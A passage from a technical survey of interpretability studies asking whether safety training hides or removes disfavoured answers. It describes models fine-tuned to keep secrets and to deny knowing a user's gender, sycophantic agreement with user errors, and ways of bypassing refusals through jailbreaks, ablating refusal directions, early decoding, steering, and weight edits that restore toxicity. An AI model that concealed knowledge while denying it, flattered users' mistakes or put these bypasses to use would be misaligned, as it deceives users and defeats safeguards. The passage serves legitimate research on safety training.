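This is a clear example of a late drop, but it comes from one instruction-tuned model, and Rana did not run the base version. The prompt also gave the model an explicit instruction, whereas a safety-trained model withholds answers without one and might do so differently.

### How much of the trace comes from the prompt

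An instruction not to use a word usually names that word, and words in the prompt can leave traces of their own, as the previous section explained. This makes a second study of forbidden concepts, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026), hard to interpret. The title refers to a psychology experiment on thought suppression, in which being told not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. Ramnauth and Scassellati wrote prompts around 17 concepts. For example, a request to describe an arctic environment might come with an instruction to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, or neither. They then trained linear probes on the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B to detect each concept.

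The probes detected forbidden concepts much more strongly than concepts the prompt left out. When the researchers averaged the vectors over all tokens, forbidding a concept raised the probe's score by 0.63, and the gap was largest at layer 1. Little processing beyond the individual words has happened by that layer, so the presence of "white bear" in the prompt probably explains most of the gap there. The scores on the concept's own tokens support this, because the probe evidently responds to those words whichever instruction surrounds them. At layer 4, those scores averaged 0.88 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.87 when it asked for the concept, and 0.07 when it didn't mention it.

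At the last token alone, the gap was smaller. It peaked at 0.28 at layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers. This pattern differs from that of an answer that forms in the middle of the network and drops near the end.

Ramnauth and Scassellati anticipated the problem and included prompts that forbade the animal by description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions") instead of by name. The probe's score still rose, by up to 0.53, so the probes were not just detecting the name. However, the description also identifies the animal, and a model that processed it correctly would represent a polar bear even without preparing to write about one. A prompt that mentions the concept without asking for it or forbidding it would make a better comparison.

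The forbidden concepts did slightly affect what the model wrote. Its replies were closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that never raised it, by 0.012 on a similarity measure. For example, when told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. But the probes gave their highest scores when the prompt asked for the concept, lower ones when it forbade it, and the lowest when it left it out. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that this is not the strong white-bear effect, in which forbidding a concept would make it more prominent than asking for it. They also describe their evidence as correlational. Their study is more informative about how models read prohibitions than about whether models form an answer and then suppress it.

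### Models trained to keep a secret

One way to avoid this problem is to train a model to hide a word that never appears in the prompt. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo, each with its own secret word. A model gives hints about its word but never outputs it, even if the user guesses correctly. The word didn't appear in the training conversations either, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

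When users asked directly for the word, the models never revealed it. But in a model whose secret was "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability at around layers 30 to 37 of 42 while the model was writing its hints, and the word disappeared before the output. The peaks in these models often came at an opening quotation mark, "a" or "the", where a noun might follow. This pattern looks very much like the suppression curve, and in this case training produced the concealment.

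The signal is less reliable than the example suggests. Cywiński and colleagues used it to guess the secret by averaging the lens's probabilities at layer 32 over each reply and excluding words the model had written. With ten prompts per model, the top guess was right at least once for 35% of the models, and one of the top five guesses was right at least once for 75%. A separate language model that read only the hints found the secret in 95% of cases.

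A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added other kinds of secret. One model learned to give advice suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. In examples the researchers picked for clarity, the lens showed strong signs of "female" during these denials. Across three kinds of secret, the lens helped an auditing model guess the secret, but it helped less than writing the start of a confession and letting the secret-keeping model continue it.

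In the follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset can leave artificial traces in a model's internal vectors, which would make lenses look more effective than they would be on an ordinary model. They therefore added ten times as much unrelated chat to the two smallest training sets.

These models are the closest match so far to safety training, because they learned to withhold something through training rather than from an instruction in the prompt. But a Taboo model needs its secret word to produce good hints, so training encouraged it to compute the word as well as hide it, whereas a model that declines to give a recipe has no other use for the recipe. Fine-tuning also taught the Taboo models the secret and how to hide it together, while safety training usually acts on knowledge from pretraining. The experiments show that a model can learn to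 hide an answer that remains readable in its later layers, but not that this usually happens when a model learns to refuse.

### When the correct answer never forms

Sycophancy provides a contrast. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's mistake even though it answers the same question correctly when nobody offers an opinion. This might suggest that the correct answer forms first and something then overrides it.

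Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They added a user opinion that always named a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", and seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. They then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without the opinion, the correct option began to score higher than the others at around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion, the user's option began to score higher at about the same depth, and the correct option did not gain a strong lead at any layer.

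Wang and colleagues' curves look more like knowledge lying dormant on a given prompt than like user opinions overriding that knowledge, which is how they describe the result. If the correct answer never leads at any layer, later layers have little to suppress.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, worked out more of the mechanism in the same model. They used only questions that it answered correctly without the user's opinion and incorrectly with it. Under the logit lens, the probabilities of all four options stayed near 25% through layer 16, and then the probability of the user's option rose. Patching showed that the opinion affected the last position from around layer 12, so it was already steering the model towards the wrong option when the model began to retrieve an answer at layer 17. A few attention heads carried most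 of this influence. When the researchers replaced the outputs of four of them with outputs from a run without the opinion, the sycophancy rate on these questions fell from 100% to 13.5%.

The lens alone could not have shown this, because before layer 17 the opinion doesn't correspond to any answer token.

The mechanism in the same model was different when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without offering an alternative. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, and replacing their outputs with outputs from before the challenge helped restore it. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer, which was already in the conversation.

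### Neurons and heads that lower particular words

Researchers have also identified individual components that lower the scores of specific tokens. The simplest are *suppression neurons*, each of which strongly lowers the scores of a small set of tokens. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of such a set, and most neurons do neither. Researchers can tell which tokens a neuron raises or lowers by comparing the vector it adds to the residual stream with each token's unembedding vector.

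*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) counted prediction neurons and suppression neurons in five versions of GPT2-medium trained from different random starting points. Prediction neurons became more common after about the halfway point of the network, and then the balance shifted suddenly to suppression neurons at the very end. This pattern was very consistent across the five versions.

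*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model examined. It suggests that they delete features the model no longer needs, rule out invalid tokens, or reduce overconfidence. Predictions did become less certain in the final layers of some Pythia models, which is consistent with reducing overconfidence. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that prediction and suppression neurons also tend to appear in the last layers of the newer OLMo-7B. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined models that run one block of layers several times. In most of them, these neurons were mainly in the closing layers, which run only once.

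Attention heads can do something similar. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail one head near the end of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because the word has just appeared. The head detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score as the next token, which makes "war" more likely.

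They tested this account by removing everything the head does except copy suppression. The remaining computation reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output across a large sample of web text. The head also lowers the score of almost any token it attends to. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

GPT-2 Small learned to suppress repeated words in pretraining, and doing so improves its predictions of ordinary text.

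Copy suppression may also contribute to Rana's results. The forbidden word appears in the prompt only when the instruction is present, and the model is then about to produce it. These same conditions activate the head in GPT-2 Small, so some of the late drop might occur even if the prompt mentioned the word without forbidding it. Copy suppression is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since attention accounted for the smaller part of the difference between successes and failures at the last layer. Testing a prompt that mentions the word neutrally would show how much it contributes.

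These components also complicate attempts to undo suppression by removing parts of a model. If a researcher removes an early component that predicts "love", the later head has nothing to suppress, so the output changes less than expected. A small change therefore doesn't prove that the removed component was unimportant. McDougall and colleagues found that two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation in one task.

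### The same drop in base models

A serious objection to using late drops as evidence about safety training is that a safety-trained model may have inherited them from pretraining. Base models already have components near the output that lower the scores of specific tokens, and in the false-label experiments they moved from right answers to wrong ones in their later layers.

It would be easy to blame the wrong stage of training for the results in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026). The study tested four vision-language models on more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. Three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe the pictures. When asked to guess the gender, all four mostly said "male", even for jobs done mainly by women. They guessed "male" for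 hairdressers 88–97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

To measure the models' internal representations, the researchers compared the vector for each image patch with lists of male and female words, and scored it by the 20 nearest words. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and then collapsed towards the last layer. Male associations did not collapse like this. The female signal also affected the answers. When the researchers removed a gender direction at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, the share of nurses the model guessed were female fell from 65% to 30%.

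Marin-Llobet and colleagues ran the same measurement on the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B and found that the female signal collapsed there too, though less severely. Pretraining had produced the pattern and instruction tuning had strengthened it, so training the models to avoid gender stereotypes does not fully explain the collapse.

This comparison covers one pair of models, with 25 images per occupation, and it measures the signal at the image positions, not at the position where the model answers. The result may not carry over to text, because when the instruction-tuned model received only the name of an occupation, the female signal for jobs such as nurse and florist grew in the late layers instead of collapsing. The comparison still shows directly that a late drop in a trained model can predate the training that seems to explain it.

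Chen and colleagues found a similar relationship for sycophancy when they compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. Post-training had amplified existing components. Seven of the ten heads that most strongly carried the user's opinion were the same in both models. The ten strongest in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed (0.118 and 0.117).

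The objection is only about what causes a late drop. If safety training strengthens existing suppression, this would still be masking, because the disfavoured answer still forms and the later layers keep it out of the text. But without the base model for comparison, a researcher can't tell how much of the drop safety training added, if any.

A fair test would combine the two comparisons suggested earlier, with the base model and with harmless prompts. Let $F$ be how far the score gap between an answer and its main competitor falls from its peak in the middle layers to the output. The part that safety training added specifically for disfavoured answers is then

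$$\big(F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{base}}\big)_{\text{disfavoured}} - \big(F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{base}}\big)_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose the gap for disfavoured answers falls by 5 points in the trained model and 2 in the base model, while the gap for harmless answers falls by 3 and 2 respectively. Training has then increased the drop by 3 points for disfavoured answers and 1 point for harmless ones. Subtracting that general effect leaves 2 points specific to disfavoured answers, compared with the 5 that the trained model alone would suggest.

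A base model hasn't learned the format of a chat, so Chen and colleagues gave it plain text to complete when comparing it with the post-trained model. They also replaced "I believe the answer is B" with "The answer is B", since a base model may not treat "I" as the user. They then retested the post-trained model with the new wording, because otherwise the difference in phrasing could have looked like an effect of training.

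## How preference training lowers toxic output with toxic weights left in place

Researchers can most easily tell what safety training added when they do the training themselves, because the models before and after training then differ by one known step. Several groups have used DPO to train models to write less toxic language, then compared individual neurons in the two versions.

### What one neuron adds

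Written out, an MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' fixed vectors $v_i$ (value vectors), each multiplied by the neuron's activation $m_i$. The activation depends on how well the input $x$ matches the neuron's key vector $k_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

In GPT-2, $f$ is the GELU function, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers at or slightly below zero.

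In GPT-2 medium, one neuron in layer 19 promotes swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash", when its activation is positive. Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". The comparison with unembedding vectors that identifies suppression neurons also shows which words these two promote.

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, too many to inspect by hand. To find the toxic ones, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream, and they selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it in direction.

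They then had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text, and an automated rater gave the continuations an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting the layer-19 neuron's value vector from the final residual stream lowered the average to 0.305, so the vector's direction affects how toxic the text is.

### What DPO did to GPT-2 medium

For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the dispreferred one was a toxic continuation made by steering GPT-2 with the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

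Training barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Yet the toxic neurons were much less active on the same prompts. Since their keys were practically the same, their inputs must have changed.

The residual stream had shifted in much the same direction on each prompt, which took it out of the region where the toxic neurons activate. The shift came from slight changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because most of the earlier neurons were inactive on these prompts. GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of whatever its value vector adds.

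Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has just two numbers, which are (3.0, 2.9) when it reaches a toxic neuron. The neuron's key is (20, −20), so $k \cdot x$ = 60 − 58 = 2, and GELU turns this into an activation of about 1.95. If each unit of activation raises a swear word's score by 3, the neuron adds about 5.9 to that score.

Now suppose 1,000 earlier neurons each have an activation of −0.1 on this prompt, and DPO changes each of their value vectors by (0.001, −0.001). The combined effect on the residual stream is

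$$1{,}000 \times (-0.1) \times (0.001,\,-0.001) = (-0.1,\; 0.1)$$

The residual stream is now (2.9, 3.0) when it reaches the toxic neuron, so $k \cdot x$ = 58 − 60 = −2 and the activation is about −0.05. The neuron no longer promotes the swear word, although its weights are unchanged. The old and new residual vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9994. If the earlier value vectors have a length of about 1, their old and new versions have a cosine similarity above 0.99999.

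The example works because the key responds to a small difference between two large numbers. With a key of (20, 0), the same shift would lower $k \cdot x$ only from 60 to 58, and the neuron would stay strongly active.

Lee and colleagues also restored the toxic behaviour by editing the surviving weights without further training, which brought the score back up to 0.458. This shows that the toxic neurons still promote toxic words when active, and that nothing later in the model blocks them. It leaves open whether DPO lowered toxicity mainly by quieting those neurons, because amplifying them would probably make any version of the model more toxic.

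### A test in four models

If DPO lowers toxicity by quieting toxic neurons, then quieting those neurons in the original model should lower toxicity about as much. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They trained each model with DPO, recorded the neurons' average activations, and then set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to those averages.

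This reproduced 23.9% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the work, ablated the most toxic neurons instead and attributed 31.8% of the reduction to them. In both versions, most of the reduction comes from elsewhere in the model.

Yang and colleagues trace it to small changes in activation throughout the model. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less along the toxicity direction than before, and the rest contributed more. The researchers sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points along the toxicity direction ("toxic") or against it ("anti-toxic"), and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. The percentages are each group's share of these neurons:

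| Value vector | Activation before DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Toxic | Negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

DPO lowered the activations of the toxic neurons and raised those of the anti-toxic ones. An anti-toxic neuron with a negative activation adds a little toxicity because the minus sign reverses its vector. Raising the activation towards zero reduces that toxicity.

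The groups' shares of the effect differ from their shares of the neurons. In Llama, all four groups contributed about equally to the reduction along the toxicity direction. In the other three models, most of the reduction came from toxic neurons with positive activations and anti-toxic neurons with negative activations.

To test the grouping, Yang and colleagues set one group after another in the original model to its activations after DPO, and measured the toxicity of the output. (They used a different automated rater from Lee and colleagues, so the scores aren't comparable.)

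| Groups set to their activations after DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxic, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| And anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| And toxic, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| *Full DPO, for comparison* | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

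The first group contains the neurons in the original explanation, which were actively promoting toxicity and whose activations then fell. Llama has about 60,000 of these neurons, and reducing all their activations lowered the score by only 0.008.

However, each group's effect can depend on which groups were changed before it, so the steps in the table are not fixed shares. The effects also don't simply add up. In Mistral, changing only the 256 most toxic neurons lowered the score to 0.455, a larger drop than changing the entire first group produced.

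The four groups together sometimes beat DPO, which is also unsurprising because they leave out every neuron whose change made the output more toxic. When the researchers changed only the omitted neurons, toxicity rose in all four models. Yang and colleagues also ran a better check, an edit that used no information from the DPO-trained models. They took the 55% of neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe and changed each one's activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. Llama's score fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, and the other three models scored lower than with DPO. The edited models' text overlapped somewhat less with reference text, but the result shows that tiny changes spread over many neurons can be enough to lower toxicity as much as DPO does.

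### Later work and larger models

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* reports that the size of a neuron's change was almost uncorrelated with how toxic its value vector was (a correlation of 0.004 at most), and suggests that the changes are largely random. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, however, found that DPO changed activations most in the neurons whose vectors aligned most strongly with the toxicity direction or against it, and least in those in between. The two results are compatible, because a correlation only measures a steady rise or fall and would miss a U-shaped curve.

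DPO also shifts the residual stream in a consistent direction in Llama-2-7B. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how DPO training changed the model's final residual vector on each prompt. Most of the changes were nearly parallel to their average, and subtracting that average brought the model's behaviour close to what it was before DPO. They conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave and not what to believe. But they took these measurements after the last layer, so the results don't show whether the computation in earlier layers stayed the same.

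Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, argues against a distributed account. In Llama-3.2-1B, copying one layer's activations from the instruction-tuned model into the base model made the base model favour preferred responses, and the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. This is weak evidence against Yang and colleagues because it comes from 80 response pairs and one pair of small models, and the tuned model had also received training other than preference training. A middle layer's activations also contain everything the earlier layers added, so the layer where copying works best may not be where training made its changes.

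For models above 8 billion parameters, the evidence covers weights but not individual toxic neurons. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints of the Tulu 3 models from before and after DPO. They found that 81% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95% in the 70-billion-parameter model were unchanged, meaning they had moved by no more than 0.00001. The changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, which fits the view that preference training lowers toxicity through changes distributed across the network. However, this was general preference training, not training against toxicity.

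Lee and colleagues guessed that DPO makes such small changes because it penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this kind of penalty had little effect on how many weights changed, which depended more on whether the training text resembled what the model would already write. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of weights unchanged, so findings about DPO may not apply to all safety training.

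### Mostly dormant, partly outweighed

In GPT-2 medium, the toxic computation looks more dormant than suppressed after DPO. Lee and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of a particular swear word on 295 prompts for which it was the original model's next word. The probability rose sharply at certain MLP blocks in the original model, but far less at those blocks after DPO. If the trained model had still been computing the word and then cancelling it, the lens should have shown a similar rise followed by a drop, as it did when Qwen followed an instruction to avoid a word.

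Some of the toxic computation stayed active, though. After the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", a swear word was still the DPO-trained model's third most likely continuation. Where anti-toxic neurons with positive activations become more active, they offset toxic contributions that other neurons still make, which is closer to suppression than to dormancy. The mix of dormancy and suppression probably varies by prompt and model, and the averages in these studies can't separate the two.

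The models may also still represent toxicity internally. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes DPO training that used ten probes to detect toxic outputs. The rate of toxic output fell from 0.23 to about 0.15, yet newly trained probes still ranked a toxic example above a harmless one about 99% of the time. A model might need to recognise toxic language to avoid it, so this is weaker evidence of masking than it seems.

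### How much unchanged weights prove

Weights can keep a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals while the computation changes, so a similarity that high does not show that DPO removed nothing. A vector can move by about 14% of its length before its similarity to the original drops to 0.99, and the worked example shows that much smaller changes can switch a neuron off. Lee and colleagues' average changes were also far smaller than 14%.

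High similarity is also normal after fine-tuning of any kind. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of several models with those of Llama-2-7B, from which they all descend. WizardMath-7B, trained on 1.8 billion tokens to improve its mathematics, still had a similarity of 0.9965. Similarity fell to 0.53 in CodeLLaMA-7B, which was trained on far more data (500 billion tokens). A similarity above 0.99 is therefore weak evidence about whether training taught a model something, hid something or removed something.

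The similarity between weights before and after training also doesn't reliably distinguish fragile safety training from more robust kinds. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared DPO with their own method, which trains a model until its internal vectors for toxic and harmless text are hard to tell apart. Under both methods, the weights of the most toxic neurons kept a similarity close to 1 with their original values. But their method changed those neurons' activations much more, and it generally held up better when the researchers tried to bring the toxicity back. The total distance the weights moved was larger under their method, so that measure did distinguish the two.

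Similar activations can hide changes too. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that the similarity of internal vectors stayed above 0.96 throughout training. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each vector as a combination of a few learned patterns. When they compared those patterns, the similarity fell as low as 0.557. Some of that drop may come from the autoencoder, because it was fitted before the fine-tuning.

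The unchanged value vectors are better evidence than the overall similarity because they show directly what a toxic neuron would add if it became active. They can't show whether any prompt still activates it, or how much that would affect the output. Lee and colleagues' restoration experiment partly resolves this for GPT-2 medium, since the toxic output returned without the model relearning any of it.

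## Refusal as a step separate from knowing the answer

DPO training against toxicity teaches a model to continue a sentence in milder words. Refusal changes the output more, because the model drops the user's subject and writes a stock reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The model has to recognise that the request is harmful, choose to refuse, and write the refusal. None of these steps requires it to lose its knowledge of the subject. Researchers have located the steps fairly well, but it is harder to tell what happens to the answer during them.

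### Recognising a harmful request

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, measured how early a model separates malicious requests from ordinary ones. They took malicious requests from three public benchmarks, had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write ordinary ones, and sampled 500 prompts. At each layer they recorded the residual vector at the last token and trained two simple classifiers on it, a linear one and a neural network with 100 neurons. The models came from five families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

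Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than chance, as expected, since the last position then holds only the last token. Accuracy approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models gave about the same results as their safety-trained versions, so the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart comes from pretraining.

The malicious and ordinary prompts came from different sources, though, and probably differed in style and subject as well as in harmfulness. A classifier that only spotted words like "bomb" would score well, so 95% accuracy doesn't prove that the early layers encode whether a prompt is harmful.

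Zhou and colleagues then used the logit lens to see what the models do next. In the 32-layer Llama-2-7b-chat, emotional words appeared at around layers 16 to 24. They were negative for malicious requests ("sorry", "unsafe") and positive for ordinary ones ("glad", "good"), and the last layers turned them into the opening words of a refusal or an answer. The base model's middle layers instead showed the same formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of request. Safety training therefore seems to have added a link between recognising a malicious request and beginning a refusal.

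These readings show no harmful answer forming in the middle layers before the refusal replaces it, but they could easily have missed one. Zhou and colleagues counted the most common tokens across all prompts, and the openings of individual answers would barely register in that count because they differ from prompt to prompt.

Jailbreaks, prompts written to get round safety training, also broke the link. The early-layer classifiers still labelled jailbreak prompts as malicious, but the words in the middle layers became ambiguous. Across seven models, those with more consistent middle-layer words on malicious requests were harder to jailbreak (a correlation of −0.81).

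### Settling on a refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the mistakes of safety-trained models to separate recognising harm from deciding whether to refuse. These models sometimes accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The internal vector for an accepted harmful request should resemble those for other harmful requests if it reflects harmfulness, or those for other accepted requests if it reflects the decision.

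The vectors Zhao and colleagues examined clustered by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, whether or not the model went on to refuse. The chat format adds markers after the request, and at the end of those markers the vectors clustered by whether the model would refuse. When the researchers left the markers out, chat models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggests that the refusal often forms there.

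The average difference between harmful and harmless requests at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference between refused and accepted requests at the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them. (In a space with several thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of 0.01 to 0.02, so some overlap remains.)

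Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse it. To test whether the two directions do different things, the researchers added a question to the prompt, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

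The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may simply elicit words that express refusal. If so, it would push the model towards "No" however the model judged the cake, so the unchanged reply is weak evidence of that judgement. The harmfulness direction moved the reply away from "No", even though it produces refusals on ordinary prompts.

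The idea of a refusal direction goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that ablating one direction at every layer largely disabled a model's refusals, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. A 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that the signal is spread redundantly across layers, because ablating a separate direction at each layer worked about as well when the experimenter skipped the layer that had supplied the original direction.

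Models also have more than one way of not answering. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction for recognising an unanswerable question was almost unrelated to the direction for safety refusals, with a similarity of 0.087 across 11 models. *HARC* (2026) treats the gap between the harmfulness and refusal directions as a weakness that jailbreaks exploit, and describes a fine-tuning method that ties the two together.

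### Writing the refusal

Kompella and Mahajan (2026) show in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* that a refusal also takes time to write. They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it replies. They computed its harm direction as the average difference between malicious prompts and their harmless counterparts, and its refusal direction as the average difference between replies that refused and replies that complied.

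The similarity between the two was at most 0.10 at every layer. The difference vector between refusing and complying also got longer with depth, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Some of that growth is probably unrelated to refusal, because residual vectors tend to get longer with depth and this model's are unusually long at layer 18.

Although the directions differ, the harm signal still drives refusal. Kompella and Mahajan tested malicious prompts in Indian languages that the model had complied with, adding the harm direction at layer 10 as the model generated each token. The model then refused 65% of these prompts, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size, and it refused only 4% of harmless prompts. Adding the direction in a single forward pass raised the probability of refusal words at layer 10, but the effect disappeared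 before the output. In this model, refusal builds up over many tokens, so a lens applied to one position would miss much of it.

Late layers can make refusal less likely as well as more likely. In Sarvam-30B, attention in the last layer lowered the score of refusal words, and halving its contribution made the model refuse 54% of the malicious prompts it would otherwise have answered. A drop in score near the output can therefore affect the safe reply instead of the disfavoured one. The researchers found that late layers opposed refusal in a similar way in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but tested the build-up over many tokens only in Sarvam-30B.

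### Starting the reply from an earlier layer

If the refusal forms in the late layers, a reply started from an earlier layer might differ. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Who's asking?* with Llama 2 13B chat, which has 40 layers. The model refused every harmful request in their original set, so they used another language model to rewrite the requests to be less obvious. They set aside 100 for testing. To produce the first token of each reply, they passed the residual vector from an earlier layer straight to the final layer. The model then wrote the rest of the reply normally.

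Without intervention, the model responded to 39% of the rewritten requests. With early decoding, at least one layer after layer 13 produced a response to 56% of them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that harmful information often remains in earlier layers even when the model's output is safe.

The comparison favours early decoding because Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every second layer, giving each request 13 attempts, while the 39% comes from a single ordinary reply. The best single layer, layer 25, reached only 40%. A fairer baseline would sample 13 ordinary replies to each request and count how many requests were answered at least once. They point out that different layers unlocked different requests, which might mean that the safeguards are spread over many layers, but some such variation would also arise by chance.

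The method also changes only the first token. If an earlier layer supplies "Sure" in place of "Sorry", the model may go on to comply by computing the rest of the answer after that token, so the vector at layer 25 need not have contained any of the instructions. The experiment is therefore evidence that the earlier layers sometimes contained a compliant opening and that the model could still produce the rest of the answer after it.

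The scoring does not support a stronger conclusion. An automated rater counted a reply as a response if it began to answer or showed willingness to, even if the content was harmless or wrong. Human raters agreed only moderately with one another (0.415 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and adding the automated rater lowered this to 0.378. Rewriting had also made about 10% of the requests harmless, and the model answered nearly all of those.

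A steering experiment in the same work gives clearer evidence that refusals depend on something other than missing knowledge. The researchers built a direction for the belief that the user is selfish and subtracted it at layer 13. The response rate rose from 39% to 52%, and the model still answered most of the harmless requests it had answered before. Steering directly against refusal raised the rate by only 7.7% in relative terms. A direction about selfishness contains no instructions for stealing an identity, so the model must already have known how to do it.

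### Numbers that a model refuses to give

A reply that begins with "Sure" shows that a model is willing to answer, but not that a specific answer has survived. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested for specific answers using numerical questions that chat models often refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They used jailbreaks to get the numbers out of three chat models. Separately, they gave each model the harmless text "This document describes", followed by the name of the country or occupation, and trained linear probes to predict the jailbroken number from the model's internal vectors.

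For the average IQ of countries, the correlation between the predicted and the jailbroken numbers exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For most questions about occupations, it was around 0.7 in the largest, Gemma-2-9b-it, and lower in the other two. (Many of these questions have no reliable true answer, so the probes predict what the model would reply and not a fact about the world.)

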